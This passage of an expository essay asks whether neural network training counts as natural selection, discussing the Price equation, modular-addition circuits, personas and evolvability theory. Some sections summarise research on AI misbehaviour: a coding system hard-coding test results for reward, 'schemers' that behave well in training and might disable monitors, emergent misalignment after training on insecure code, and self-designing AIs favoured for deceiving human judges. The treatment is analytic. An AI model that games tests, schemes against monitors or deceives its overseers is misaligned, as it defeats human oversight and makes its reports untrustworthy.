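The high correlations are unsurprising, since the Price equation is an identity and the estimates had to match apart from sampling error. The tests mainly show that roughly 500 to 1,000 sampled answers are often enough to estimate the equation's terms in small models.

The equation also can't predict future change, because calculating an answer's fitness requires the model from after the update. Soubki and colleagues therefore describe it as a way of accounting for past change. A forecast would need a further rule for how the policy and the traits change together. Extending the early trend would have failed in their experiment, since the features levelled off after three to five updates while the share of correct answers kept rising. They suggest monitoring unwanted traits throughout training and subtracting a penalty for them from the reward.

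### Circles that compete for weight

Selection among answers doesn't explain how the network computes them. To explain this, some researchers look for competition among circuits, which they have studied most closely in networks that learn modular addition. Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so on a clock with 59 hours, 40 + 30 = 11.

A network trained on modular addition often arranges the numbers around circles, so that adding a number corresponds to a rotation. One circle places consecutive numbers next to each other. Another might space them eight places apart, so that 1 sits where 8 was on the first circle. With 59 numbers there are 29 circles, each with its own frequency. A network with random starting parameters contains faint traces of all of them, but usually only three to five remain after training.

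Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, compared the circles to species competing for limited resources. A circle's strength, which they call its signal, corresponds to a species' population size. The resource is the embedding, the list of adjustable values that represents each number, and longer lists let more circles survive. Weight decay, which shrinks all the parameters slightly at each step, makes the resource scarce. Without it, every circle survives, and the network doesn't correctly answer sums it wasn't trained on.

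Weight decay shrinks every circle at first, but the successful ones shrink less. If one circle's signal falls from 10 to 9 and another's falls from 10 to 6, the first circle's share of their combined signal rises from 50 to 60 per cent, so its fitness is 1.2. By Gardner's criterion, this is selection among parts of a single network.

Unlike the Price equation, the study predicted which circles would survive. Circles with a strong signal at the start, or one that grew quickly in the first few steps, were more likely to survive. The correlation between starting signal and survival rate was 0.85. A classifier that used both measures classified 83.8 per cent of the circles correctly, but this figure is hard to judge without knowing whether the researchers balanced the two groups. If they did not, and four or five of 29 circles survive, a rule that always predicts extinction is right 83 to 86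 per cent of the time.

Their intervention is better evidence. They changed the starting strength of one circle and left the others alone. The circle nearly always survived when it started much stronger than the rest, and rarely survived when it started much weaker. This is the kind of test needed to apply Sober's distinction, and the result indicates selection for a strong start.

The ecological comparison works less well for the equations. Ding and colleagues began with the Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and prey, in which some terms multiply the sizes of two populations, because predators and prey have to meet. These terms made the model overfit, and its errors grew quickly when it had to reproduce a whole training run. A simpler equation did better:

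$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = \sum_j a_{ij}x_j + b_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the signal of circle $i$ and the constants $a_{ij}$ say how much each circle speeds up or slows down the others. In the predator–prey equations, a species with no members stays at zero. In the simpler equation, a circle with no signal can start to grow, because its growth doesn't depend only on its own size. So although the equation describes interacting parts, it gives no sign that the parts reproduce.

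A circle's value to the network also depends on which other circles are present, just as some alleles do well only alongside certain others. Ding and colleagues removed all but one, two or three circles from trained networks, and only the networks left with three could bring the error close to zero. A simplified calculation suggests that a single circle barely separates the correct answer from the best wrong one, and that adding circles widens the gap. If each possible answer on the 59-hour clock is scored by the cosine of its angle from the correct one, the correct answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer on a single circle scores 0.994. Averaging over the circles with frequencies 1 and 8 lowers the best wrong score to 0.84, and adding frequency 21 lowers it to 0.70.

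In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how frequencies compete inside individual neurons. Their network had 512 neurons and performed addition modulo 23, which allows 11 frequencies. Each neuron starts with a mixture of frequencies and ends up with one. They proved, for a simplified version of the network, that the winner is the frequency with the largest starting magnitude and the best starting alignment between the neuron's input and output waves. It grows exponentially faster than the rest.

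In this analysis, while the parameters are small, the frequencies compete like runners in a race, without affecting one another's growth. Garson's account of selection in the brain would probably exclude this kind of competition, since he requires the members of a group to affect one another's chances of lasting. The scale matters too, since ten of the 11 frequencies lose within each neuron, but the 512 neurons together retain all 11.

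Circles and frequencies don't leave copies in either study. A successful circle remains the same circle as its weights grow, just as a growing crystal remains the same crystal. Its weights persist from one step to the next, which gives it something like memory. A supporter of the selection view can say that Price counted growing crystals as selection. A critic can say that this is the weak kind of selection, which chooses among circles present at the start. Ding and colleagues found some evidence for the critic, since recognisable traces of the winning circles exist before training. But training still has to strengthen these traces and connect them to the rest of the network before they become working circuits.

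### Strategies that share parts

A circuit should be distinguishable from competing circuits to be a unit of selection. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, found a case where this is difficult. They trained a small transformer, the type of network used in most language models, to label handwritten characters. Each sequence showed two labeled characters and then a third to label, which always belonged to the same class as one of the first two.

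The network could solve this in two ways. It could find the matching character in the sequence and copy its label, which the researchers call in-context learning. Or it could use the character-label pairs stored in its parameters during training to pick the correct label from the two in the sequence. To see which strategy dominated, Singh and colleagues swapped the two labels in a test sequence. A network that copies then gives the swapped label, whereas one that relies on stored pairs gives the original one.

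Copying appeared first and dominated early in training. It coexisted with the use of stored pairings between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and stored pairings had taken over by the end. Both strategies used the same second-layer attention heads, which move information between positions in the sequence, so the shift only looks like one species replacing another. The main change was in the first layer, where heads switched from attending to the previous position to attending to the current one.

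Singh and colleagues confirmed this by combining layers from different stages of training. When they put the final second layer into earlier versions of the network, every version from after the heads first formed behaved almost as it had originally. When they fixed the first layer at an early stage, later training hardly changed the network's behaviour. The second layer had therefore stayed much the same while the strategy changed.

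The strategies also helped each other. Copying couldn't emerge quickly on its own in this setup and depended on the slower strategy to develop the parts they shared. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of competition and cooperation "coopetition". If we treat each strategy as a member of a population, the change is variational, since one strategy's share rose as the other's fell. If we follow the attention heads, the change is transformational, since the first layer's heads changed what they did. The two strategies also shared most of the second layer, so much of what training preserved was part of both.

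### Motives with the same behaviour in training

The behavioral selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2025, applies selection to a system's goals more directly than views that focus on answers or circuits. In this model, selection acts on "cognitive patterns", roughly the goals, drives and habits that produce an AI system's actions. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post on the Alignment Forum, explains how to use it. One draws a diagram of an action's possible consequences, including the influence that the pattern behind it will have on the system after release. Then one asks which patterns would act in training in ways that most cause their own selection.

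Suppose that a coding system earns a reward when its program passes a set of tests, and that it can cheat by writing the expected results into the program. The post describes three kinds of pattern that would all do this:

- A fitness-seeker pursues the reward, or its own continued influence, for its own sake.
- A schemer pursues some long-term goal and wants influence after release as a means to it.
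- A kludge is a collection of narrower aims that happened to do well in training, such as making tests pass or pleasing the user.

A schemer and a kludge behave the same way in training but may behave very differently outside it. A schemer might try to disable the systems that monitor it, while a kludge would be unlikely to pursue strategies so unlike anything it had done before. In Sober's terms, there is selection for the cheating, because it earns the reward, but only selection of the motive behind it. Patterns that behave identically in training have the same fitness, so selection can't determine which of them the system ends up with.

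The model therefore defines a pattern's fitness as its success in bringing about its own future influence, and the parameters carry the pattern from one update to the next. The objection about copying is more serious here because a rewarded pattern leaves no offspring. The update strengthens the parameters behind the pattern and may change the pattern in the same step, so a schemer that behaves well to protect its goal might have that goal altered anyway. If an update reshapes motives as much as it strengthens them, much of the change belongs in the transmission term, and a model based on selection will miss it. Nobody has yet measured the shares of such patterns in a network, as Ding and colleagues did for circles.

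The post acknowledges that the model also leaves out how a system's own reflection affects its motives, though the post says reflection might be their dominant cause. It also leaves out changes after release, such as those that could spread between copies of a system through shared memory, much as culture shapes people's motives.

### Characters learned from text

If selection leaves several motives tied, the outcome depends on which were already more likely when post-training began, because under Bayes' rule, hypotheses that predict the data equally well keep their relative probabilities. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of the AI company Anthropic offer an account of which motives these are, and they credit the basic idea to earlier writers.

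To predict the text of novels, speeches and web forums, a model has to learn how people and fictional characters of many kinds behave. Marks and colleagues call these learned characters personas. In their account, post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely explain how the system behaves. *The Persona Selection Model* also describes a stricter version, in which each training example acts as evidence about the Assistant's character. Characters who would have given the answer in the example become more probable and the others less so, much as in Bayesian updating. The hypotheses about the Assistant vary, the likelihood of the training examples under each hypothesis corresponds to fitness, and the revised probabilities persist.

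This could explain a result by Jan Betley and colleagues. They trained language models to write insecure computer code, and in conversations unrelated to code the models then expressed a desire to harm people. Suppose that before training the Assistant has a probability of 0.98 of being a competent helper and 0.02 of being malicious, and that a helper would write insecure code 1 per cent of the time and a malicious character 50 per cent. One example of insecure code then raises the probability of malice to about 0.5. If the user had asked for insecure code, and either character would therefore write it 90 per cent of the time, the probability would stay at 0.02. Other researchers have found that adding such a request to the training prompts prevents the broader change, although the code is the same.

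*A Case for Model Persona Research* describes personas as bundles of traits that are correlated in the pre-training data. Training that rewards one trait in a bundle should then also strengthen the others, which is a form of trait hitchhiking. Belyaev's foxes, for example, were bred for tameness and also became floppy-eared. The Price equation includes the covariance between a trait and fitness, and personas may explain why that covariance exists.

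There is some evidence for personas inside networks. A study of OpenAI's GPT-4o found a feature that strongly controlled this broad misbehaviour and was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pre-training documents. Features found in a pre-trained model also tend to work in its post-trained version, which is what we would expect if post-training mostly changes which characters are likely and not the concepts themselves. But Marks and colleagues point out that concepts kept from pre-training may be easier for researchers to interpret than new ones, which would bias the evidence in favour of their account.

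They regard the strict Bayesian version as somewhat too strong. Small pre-trained models that learned to solve difficult chess puzzles appeared to acquire new abilities, which is hard to describe as choosing among existing characters. They also expect that much longer post-training could create goals that belong to no persona. At one extreme, the network would have its own aims and use the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it would resemble an operating system, with no aims beyond running the character. In between, a simple mechanism might switch among personas to keep users engaged, even though no persona had that goal.

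One experiment by Marks and colleagues bears on where the Assistant's preferences reside. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, a message in which a user promised to toss a coin, then ask about dice if it landed heads or for help poisoning a city's water if it landed tails. The message stopped just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across 50 such messages, the pre-trained version mostly gave the two results equal chances. The model was completing the user's words, so post-training had affected more than the Assistant's own lines. The researchers don't think this or their other observations settle which picture is right.

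The objection about copying applies to personas too, since post-training changes how likely a character is without copying it. Characters that become less likely do not disappear either. When Marks and colleagues gave another Anthropic model a request for a poem without the formatting that marks a conversation, it treated the request as part of a computer file and continued the file, as a pre-trained model might, instead of writing a poem. The Assistant had become dominant in conversations, but the model could still produce the other kinds of text it had learned to predict.

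## Does the choice of population decide what counts as selection?

Soubki and colleagues treat a model's possible answers as the population, while critics who see no selection in training count only the network. Both may be describing the same update. Suppose that a network answers a certain question "yes" with a probability of 0.20, that "yes" earns a reward and "no" earns nothing, and that one update raises the probability to 0.26. Let the trait be 1 for the answer "yes", 0 for the answer "no", and the probability of "yes" for a whole network. The average trait rises by 0.06 on every description, but the Price equation splits the rise differently for different populations:

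| Population | Members before the update | Fitness | Selection term | Transmission term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network alone | One network, trait 0.20 | 1 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Its answers | "Yes" (share 0.20), "no" (share 0.80) | 1.3 and 0.925 | 0.06 | 0 |
| An imagined cloud of networks | Half with trait 0.28, half with trait 0.12 | 1.75 and 0.25 | 0.06 | 0 |

If the population is the lone network, its whole rise from 0.20 to 0.26 counts as transmission, as in the earlier SGD step. If the population is the answers, fitness is 0.26/0.20 = 1.3 for "yes" and 0.74/0.80 = 0.925 for "no". The covariance of fitness with the trait is 0.06, which is the whole rise, so nothing is left for transmission. The cloud consists of hypothetical networks whose parameters differ slightly from the real one's. Its better half averages 0.28 and its worse half 0.12. If the better half leaves seven copies for every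 one that the worse half leaves, the cloud's average becomes 7/8 × 0.28 + 1/8 × 0.12 = 0.26, and the whole rise is selection among parameter settings.

The fitnesses in the cloud are worked out backwards from 0.26, and other clouds could give the same value. For example, if half the networks had a trait of 0.30 and half 0.10, fitnesses of 1.6 and 0.4 would also give 0.26. There is no such freedom when the population is the answers, because the update itself fixes their shares before and after.

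Frank suggests two more candidates for the population. He calls SGD a "quasi-population method" because it averages the gradients from a batch of examples, and he treats the parameter settings Adam has visited as a population spread over time. But SGD gives every example in the batch the same weight, and Adam shrinks the weight of every past gradient by the same factor at each step, however well the network was doing when that gradient was computed. Neither gives more weight to the members that did better, so these are populations only in the statistical sense.

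### An identity without causes

The arithmetic is correct in every row of the table, so it can't show which description is right. The economist Matthijs van Veelen has criticised the Price equation on similar grounds since 2005. He restated the criticism in a debate that Bourrat, Godsoe and colleagues (2023) published as *What is the price of using the Price equation in ecology?* He wrote that there are "a million tautological ways to rewrite or partition change", and argued that a partition can be true by definition and general, or true by definition and meaningful, but not all three, because its terms get a meaning only from assumptions about what produced the change. *The problem with the price equation* (2020) makes the same argument about the equation's regression coefficients, and says that the failure to see this has damaged research on social evolution.

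*The Generalized Price Equation* (van Veelen, 2024) derives a separate Price-like equation for every statistical model of how fitness depends on a trait. In the earlier worked example, variants with trait values of 1, 2 and 3 had fitnesses of 0.833, 0.833 and 1.667. Fitting a straight line to these gives the trait a coefficient of +0.355. Adding the square of the trait makes the fit exact, with coefficients of −1.25 for the trait and +0.417 for its square. Both models give the same selection term, 0.217, although the trait's coefficient changes sign. Van Veelen argues that the coefficients are meaningful only if the model behind them generated the data, and that choosing the model is a matter for ordinary statistics.

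Chance can also look like selection when the population is small. In one of van Veelen's examples, one parent has a certain gene and two offspring, and the other has neither the gene nor any offspring. The equation's regression coefficient is 2, but two parents are too few to establish that the gene had any effect. *Natural Selection beyond Life*, a workshop report, warns that chance can inflate the covariance.

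In a related criticism, Van Veelen and others compared the equation to a footballer who, when asked how his team will win, says "by scoring more goals than the other team". Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs this answer, and that without a shared definition of selection, researchers may argue about different things under the same name or mistake one thing for two different things. Bourrat attributes the dispute to different expectations. Critics want a model that makes predictions, while supporters want a common language that aids understanding. He thinks science has room for both.

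Gardner's best example of the equation's value is the long argument over whether benefits to relatives or benefits to groups explain altruism. He holds that the two explanations divide the same selection term in different ways. Van Veelen (2020), in *The group selection-inclusive fitness equivalence claim*, rejects this equivalence as "not true and not relevant". Even if Gardner is right, his example doesn't settle the case of the network. The two explanations of altruism use the same population and agree on how much selection there was, whereas the selection term for the network is 0 if the population is the lone network and 0.06 if the population is its answers.

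Frank accepts that the equation has no causal content of its own. In *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026), he writes that a causal reading needs further assumptions and almost always has a subjective component. He also compares natural selection with backpropagation, which computes a network's gradient by tracing the error back through its layers, and argues that both assign credit for success to the underlying genes or parameters. The similarity is real, but backpropagation does this by calculation inside one network, so the comparison doesn't require a population.

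### Removing selection to see what changes

In *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, the philosophers Okasha and Otsuka accept that the equation is causally neutral. But they argue that dividing a change into selection and transmission means attributing it to causes, which requires knowing how much change there would have been if one cause had been absent. The change due to selection is the actual change minus the change in an imagined population where every member has the average fitness and everything else is the same.

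Equalising fitness while leaving everything else unchanged requires a causal assumption, that fitness doesn't affect the traits of a population's members or how they pass them on. Okasha and Otsuka describe a gene that raises fertility and also makes its carriers move to a place with high radiation, where they survive less well and their offspring have more mutations. In this case, selection and transmission don't correspond to separate mechanisms.

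The same reasoning shows how a covariance can suggest the wrong unit. Take two herds of ten deer, one with eight fast deer and the other with two. Fast deer leave 1.5 young and slow deer leave 1, whichever herd they live in. The overall proportion of fast deer rises from 0.5 to 0.6. A version of the Price equation for groups assigns 0.036 of this rise to differences between herds and 0.064 to differences within them. But no deer gained anything from its herd. The first herd did better only because it had more fast deer, which the biologist George Williams called a fortuitous group benefit. Price and Hamilton hoped the equation would separate the levels of selection, but it can do so only if one also knows whether the group affects its members' fitness.

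Glymour (2026), in *The Price Equation and Causal Interpretation*, objects that Okasha and Otsuka's counterfactuals are poorly justified and that hidden common causes may make the effects impossible to estimate. He would instead use partial derivatives of the right-hand side of the Price equation. Hidden common causes are a smaller problem in training a network than in wild populations, because an engineer can save the network, run the same update twice with different rewards, and compare the results.

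### Groups that anyone may redraw

Grimmer's free choice of groups complicates the search for a unit of selection, because the same change can be attributed entirely to selection between groups or entirely to selection within them. Suppose there are four equally common asexual clones, two that leave one offspring per member and two that leave three. If clones with the same number of offspring are grouped together, the better group's share rises from one half to three quarters, and nothing changes inside either group. If each group instead contains one clone of each kind, the groups keep equal shares, and the better clone rises from one half to three quarters inside each, which produces the same next generation.

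There is therefore no point in searching for the true unit of selection among these groups, because whoever does the accounting chooses their boundaries. But each clone leaves the same number of offspring, one or three, in both accounts, because its success doesn't depend on its companions. Grimmer is free to choose the boundaries only because of this independence. If a clone did better in the company of altruists, one couldn't work out each group's evolution separately, and it would matter which clones lived together.

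So his result rules out arbitrary groups without making every choice of unit arbitrary. It also applies only to groups of things that reproduce. A network's answers aren't a group of networks, so the result doesn't justify moving from one row of the table to another. Queller (2020), in *The gene's eye view, the gouldian knot, fisherian swords*, goes further and argues on causal grounds that genes are a privileged unit because they are both replicators and interactors. In an asexual lineage, however, all the genes are passed on together, so their shares alone can't show which of them caused the lineage's success.

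### Three tests for a real population

These arguments suggest three tests. The members of the population should exist together as rivals, their differences in fitness should cause the change, and success in one step should carry over to the next. These tests can't serve as a definition, since Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, pointed out that the standard verbal summaries of natural selection have counterexamples and don't correspond neatly to the formal models. Gardner would also object to requiring competition for scarce resources, because lineages that grow without limit still undergo selection if they grow at different rates. The first test therefore requires only rivals whose shares can change at one another's expense.

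The lone network fails at once. It has no rivals, and there are no differences in fitness to remove.

The model's answers are a better choice of population, because "yes" can gain probability only if "no" loses it, and the training program actually compares answers. If it samples eight at a time, there is a 17 per cent chance that none of them is "yes". The rewards are then all equal, so an algorithm that scores answers against the group's average makes no change. The causal test can also be run in practice by giving "yes" and "no" the same reward and repeating the update. If the 0.06 change disappears on average, the difference in reward caused it.

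The choice of population determines what the Price equation counts as selection, but not what caused the change. The network uses the same parameters to answer many questions, so training on another question could have raised the probability of answering "yes" to this one. This happened when Soubki and colleagues' models learned to agree with wrong hints that had never earned a reward. The Price equation would still give a selection term of 0.06 for the answers to this question, even though selection among them didn't cause the rise.

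For the causal test, rewards matter more than the fitness of 1.3, which records only one update. "Yes" couldn't keep that fitness for long, since multiplying a probability above 0.77 by 1.3 would give more than one. The reward can stay the same whatever the probabilities are. *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, which deals with the standard condition for helping relatives to evolve, similarly requires meaningful terms to separate a model's parameters from the current state of the population. Replicator dynamics does this for the answers, because each answer's growth depends on its fixed reward and on the average reward, which changes with the probabilities.

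Success also carries over, even though answers leave no offspring, because the next update starts from 0.26. Traits inside the network are harder to test because an update can change both the traits and the shares of the answers. Similarly, the gene that raises fertility also sends its carriers towards radiation.

The imagined cloud fails all three tests. Its members never exist together, and changing the fitness assigned to them would not change what the computer does. The cloud also does not carry over to the next step. If another update raised the probability of "yes" to 0.32, no change in the members' shares could account for it, because no member has a trait above 0.28, so one would have to invent a new cloud. CMA-ES does create and score a cloud of networks, so there the same description applies to networks that actually compete.

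### Networks that copy one another

Population-based training, which overwrites the worst of several networks with copies of the best, passes the tests for selection more easily than any method that updates a single network. Engineers usually also copy the better network's settings, such as its learning rate, and then change them slightly at random. The networks compete for a fixed number of places, and a copy inherits all the parameters together, as in asexual reproduction. The settings vary blindly, unlike the parameters, which SGD changes to reduce the loss.

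The four networks described earlier had parameter values of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.6, and a higher value meant better performance. Suppose that a copy of the best network replaces the worst, and that the best network also learns fastest, so a round of SGD adds 0.2 to it and to its copy but 0.1 to the others. The round ends with values of 1.3, 1.5, 1.8 and 1.8. The average rises from 1.3 to 1.6, and the Price equation assigns 0.15 of the rise to selection and 0.15 to transmission.

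Okasha and Otsuka's method gives different figures. Without copying, the four networks would have ended with an average of 1.425, so copying made a difference of 0.175. Without SGD, the average would have been 1.45, so SGD made a difference of 0.15. These differences add up to 0.325, more than the actual rise of 0.30. The extra 0.025 arises because the network that left the most copies also learned fastest, so each cause made the other more effective. Okasha and Otsuka show that the two differences add up to the total only when fitness is uncorrelated with the change in transmission. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that selection was responsible for exactly half of the improvement.

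The overwritten network left no descendants and never went through the round of SGD, so the calculation includes a guess at its gain. Price set such values to zero, which would make the difference due to copying 0.20 instead of 0.175. Okasha and Otsuka prefer to use the gain that the member would have had. Biologists can't observe that gain in an animal that died without young, but an engineer can observe it by saving the overwritten network and training it anyway.

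### AI systems that design their successors

Population-based training copies networks almost exactly. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models the case where descendants may differ greatly from their parents. Each AI program designs its successors, and its fitness is the amount of computing power that people give to its descendants. Most DNA mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, but a program might design a successor that barely resembles it. Harris therefore represents evolution as a walk along an endlessly branching tree of programs, in which no program ever appears twice.

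The programs compete for shares of a total, and the causal test is easy to imagine because people could give every program the same computing power. Heredity is doubtful. Suppose two equally common programs have fitnesses of 1 and 3. The weaker program designs successors as fit as itself, but the stronger designs successors with a fitness of only 0.5. Selection raises the share of the stronger program's descendants to three quarters, but average fitness falls from 2 to 0.625 because the selection term is +0.5 and the transmission term is −1.875.

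If both lines continue in the same way, the weaker program's descendants outnumber the stronger program's by the third generation. Harris therefore measures long-run success by a "lineage exponent", the average growth of a program's line of descent over many generations. A program's own performance can predict this exponent poorly. He shows that, without further assumptions, fitness need not increase and may fall towards zero.

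He obtains steady improvement by adding two conditions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which starts a line of identical descendants. Fitness then converges to the highest value the programs can reach. Faithful copying lets a good design survive long enough to spread, even when most redesigns are worse.

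A program can have high fitness without being useful to people. If human judges allocate the computing power, a program may gain by deceiving them. Suppose its allocation is the sum of a score for real ability and a score for how far it misleads the judges. A program with scores of 4 and 2 then gets more than an honest one with 5 and 0, and Harris shows that evolution favours both ability and deception. This is selection *for* deception in Sober's sense, because misleading the judges itself earns the extra computing power. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human judgment. This would remove the reward for misleading a judge, but a program might still cheat on the task.

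The model leaves out communication between AI systems, and its programs can't adjust their designs in response to what other programs or people do. If they could, one program's success might depend on which others were present. Lines of descent would then no longer be independent, and one could no longer choose the groups freely as in Grimmer's result.

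## Do selection and gradient descent find the same solutions?

If selection and gradient descent reach the same kinds of solution, biologists' findings about evolved organisms should apply to trained networks, even if SGD involves no selection. The small-mutation theorems show that the two processes move in the same direction on average over very small steps. They don't show what either process can find with realistic numbers of variants, examples and steps.

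### One score or a slope for every parameter

A selection event gives one result per variant, such as how many offspring it left, whereas backpropagation gives the slope of the loss for every parameter. Backpropagation takes about as much computation as a few runs of the network, however many parameters there are.

Suppose the loss rises by 3 per unit of one parameter and falls by 4 per unit of another, so the gradient is (3, −4). A process that can only score variants has to estimate this gradient by nudging the parameters and comparing losses. If it nudges both up equally, the loss changes at a rate of 3 − 4 = −1. If it nudges the first up and the second down by the same amount, the rate is 3 + 4 = 7. The usual estimate multiplies the rate by the direction of the nudge, which gives (−1, −1) in the first case and (7, −7) in the second. These average to exactly (3, −4), but each is a distance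 of 5 from it, which is the length of the gradient itself.

With $N$ parameters, each nudged up or down at random, the squared length of a single estimate averages $N$ times that of the gradient $g$. Averaging $n$ independent tests leaves an expected squared error of

$$E\|\hat g - g\|^2 = \frac{N-1}{n}\,\|g\|^2.$$

| Parameters | Typical error of one test, in gradient lengths | Tests needed for an error of one gradient length |
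|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 90 | 9.4 | 89 |
| 7,489 | 87 | 7,488 |
| 1 billion | 32,000 | 1 billion |

Whitelam and colleagues trained the networks of 90 and 7,489 parameters by mutating them and testing the result, and their scheme has the same problem. Under their strictest rule, the average step is about 0.4 times the mutation size, however many parameters there are. But every parameter also moves at random, with a variance per step of half the squared mutation size. If the gradient keeps the same direction, the directed movement overtakes the random movement only after about $\pi N$ mutations, where $N$ is the number of parameters. That is 283 mutations for the small network and 23,500 for the larger one. Whitelam and colleagues conclude that networks produced by the two methods will generalise equally well, which follows for the average over many runs but not for a single run.

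Random movement isn't always harmful, though. In the two-parameter example, a small step against the estimate (−1, −1) lowers the loss by 1 per unit of learning rate, and a step against (7, −7) lowers it by 49. The average is 25, the same as for a step against the true gradient, so to first order the noise doesn't reduce the average improvement. It does harm only where the loss curves, because sideways movement then raises the loss. If the loss curves in 50 directions out of a billion, random movement in the others makes no difference, and the size of the handicap depends on those 50.

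### What selection can learn

*Evolvability* (Valiant, 2009) gives a mathematical theory of whether some tasks are out of reach for selection, however long it runs. In this theory, an organism's circuit receives many yes-or-no inputs, such as whether each of $n$ proteins is present, and produces a yes-or-no output, such as whether to make another protein. Each combination of inputs has a best output, and the circuit's performance is the fraction of cases it gets right minus the fraction it gets wrong.

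In each generation a limited number of mutants arise, and each meets its own random sample of conditions. If any mutants beat the current circuit by more than a set tolerance, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, the circuit may stay as it is or be replaced by a mutant that is not noticeably worse. Valiant calls a class of functions evolvable if this process almost certainly comes close to the best output from any starting circuit, using numbers of mutants, conditions and generations that grow only polynomially with the number of inputs $n$. Polynomial growth is like $n^2$ or $n^3$, not $2^n$. With 100 inputs, $n^2$ is 10,000 and $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$.

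Valiant proved that functions of the form "proteins 1, 2 and 3 are all present" are evolvable if every combination of inputs is equally common. For this function, a circuit that always outputs yes is right an eighth of the time, so its score (the fraction right minus the fraction wrong) is −0.75. A mutant that responds only to protein 4 is right half the time and scores 0, so it can spread even though protein 4 is irrelevant. Swapping protein 4 for protein 1 raises the score to 0.25, adding protein 2 raises it to 0.75, and adding protein 3 raises it to 1, so selection can favor each change by itself.

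A sample size that grows polynomially can still be unrealistically large. For 100 inputs and an allowed error of 0.1, the sample size in Valiant's proof is at least $2^{63}$, or about nine billion billion conditions per mutant. That many are sufficient for the proof, but much smaller samples may be enough.

Parity functions, which output yes when an odd number of the proteins in some subset are present, are not evolvable. Any two different parity functions agree on exactly half of the possible inputs, so if the right subset is proteins 1, 3 and 4, a circuit that tracks 1 and 3 scores 0, the same as one that tracks 2 and 7. With 30 proteins there are over a billion subsets, and every wrong one scores 0. Yet parity is easy to learn from individual examples. Each example gives one equation in odd-and-even arithmetic, and a little over 30 random examples usually determine the subset. Valiant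 grants that parity may look biologically unnatural, and says his theory predicts this.

Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that Valiant's model is equivalent to learning from correlational statistical queries, and Kanade (2011) restates the theorem in *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability*. A learner that uses statistical queries never sees individual examples. It chooses a function of an example's input $x$ and its label $y$ (the correct answer), and receives the average of that function over all the data, to within some tolerance. In a correlational statistical query, the function must have the form $y\,\phi(x)$, so the learner finds out only how strongly the label correlates with some function of the input.

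Anything evolvable can be learned from correlational queries, because a circuit's performance is itself a correlation between its output and the best output. Conversely, Feldman designed mutations whose success or failure reveals the answers to a learner's queries, so some genome and system of mutation could evolve anything that can be learned from such queries. But there is no reason to expect real DNA to work like that. The theorem also assumes yes-or-no functions, Valiant's measure of performance and polynomial limits on all resources.

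If labels are +1 or −1, the restriction to correlations matters less than it seems to. Any query $\phi(x, y)$ splits into two parts:

$$\phi(x,y) = \frac{\phi(x,1)+\phi(x,-1)}{2} + y\,\frac{\phi(x,1)-\phi(x,-1)}{2}.$$

The first part contains no label, and the second is correlational. A process that already has the distribution of inputs built in therefore loses nothing from the restriction, but the restriction matters when one method has to work for every distribution. Kanade reports that linear separators, which output yes when a weighted sum of the inputs passes a threshold, are not evolvable in this sense, even to an accuracy slightly better than chance. A single artificial neuron computes such a function, and ordinary algorithms can learn it for every distribution.

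These results count against the idea that evolution must be more powerful than learning because its products are so impressive. Feldman and Valiant describe that idea as a temptation to seek "some mystical extra power in evolution". They instead treat evolution as a constrained form of learning.

### What a gradient reveals about individual examples

A gradient also comes from averaging over examples, so SGD might be subject to the same limits. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, showed that whether it is depends on the number of examples in each batch, $b$, and the precision $\rho$ to which the computer rounds each entry of the gradient. SGD can always learn anything learnable from statistical queries. If $b\rho$ is below 1/8, it can also learn anything learnable from individual examples, including parity. If $b\rho^2$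 is larger than a certain logarithmic factor, it can learn only what is learnable from statistical queries. With ten bits of precision, $\rho$ is about 0.001, so the first result covers batches of up to 127 examples, and the second applies to batches larger than roughly a million times the logarithmic factor. The theorems don't settle what happens at batch sizes in between.

Precision matters because a precise enough average can reveal a single example. Suppose we want to know how many examples in a batch of four have 1 as their first input. The fraction that do must be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so an estimate with an error below 0.125 gives the exact number. Further questions about new batches can add conditions, such as beginning with 1, 0, 1, until exactly one example in a batch meets them. The averages for that batch then reveal the rest of the example.

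This procedure depends on asking many questions about the *same* batch. A gradient does this because each of its entries is a separate average over that batch. Abbe and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Yang, who allowed only one yes-or-no question per batch and proved that such a learner, even with perfect precision, can't match one that sees examples. Yang's learner is much closer to selection in Valiant's model, where each mutant is tested on its own sample of conditions and gets one score. For yes-or-no functions and a known distribution of inputs, selection and SGD with large batches and coarse rounding can learn the same things, apart from differences in speed. SGD can learn more with small batches and fine rounding.

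Abbe and colleagues prove this with networks built for the purpose. The starting parameters form circuits that run another learning algorithm, and the gradient steps feed it data. A standard network with random starting parameters may still fail to learn parity. Their result describes the limits of gradient descent, as Feldman's does for evolution.

More ordinary training can also get past the correlational limit. For the squared loss, one term of the gradient multiplies the label by a function of the input and the other doesn't contain the label, so a single pass through fresh data amounts to asking correlational queries. *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* (Lee, Oko and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when SGD uses the same batch twice. Each input is a list of $d$ random numbers from a bell curve, and the label depends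 only on $z$, the input's position along one hidden direction.

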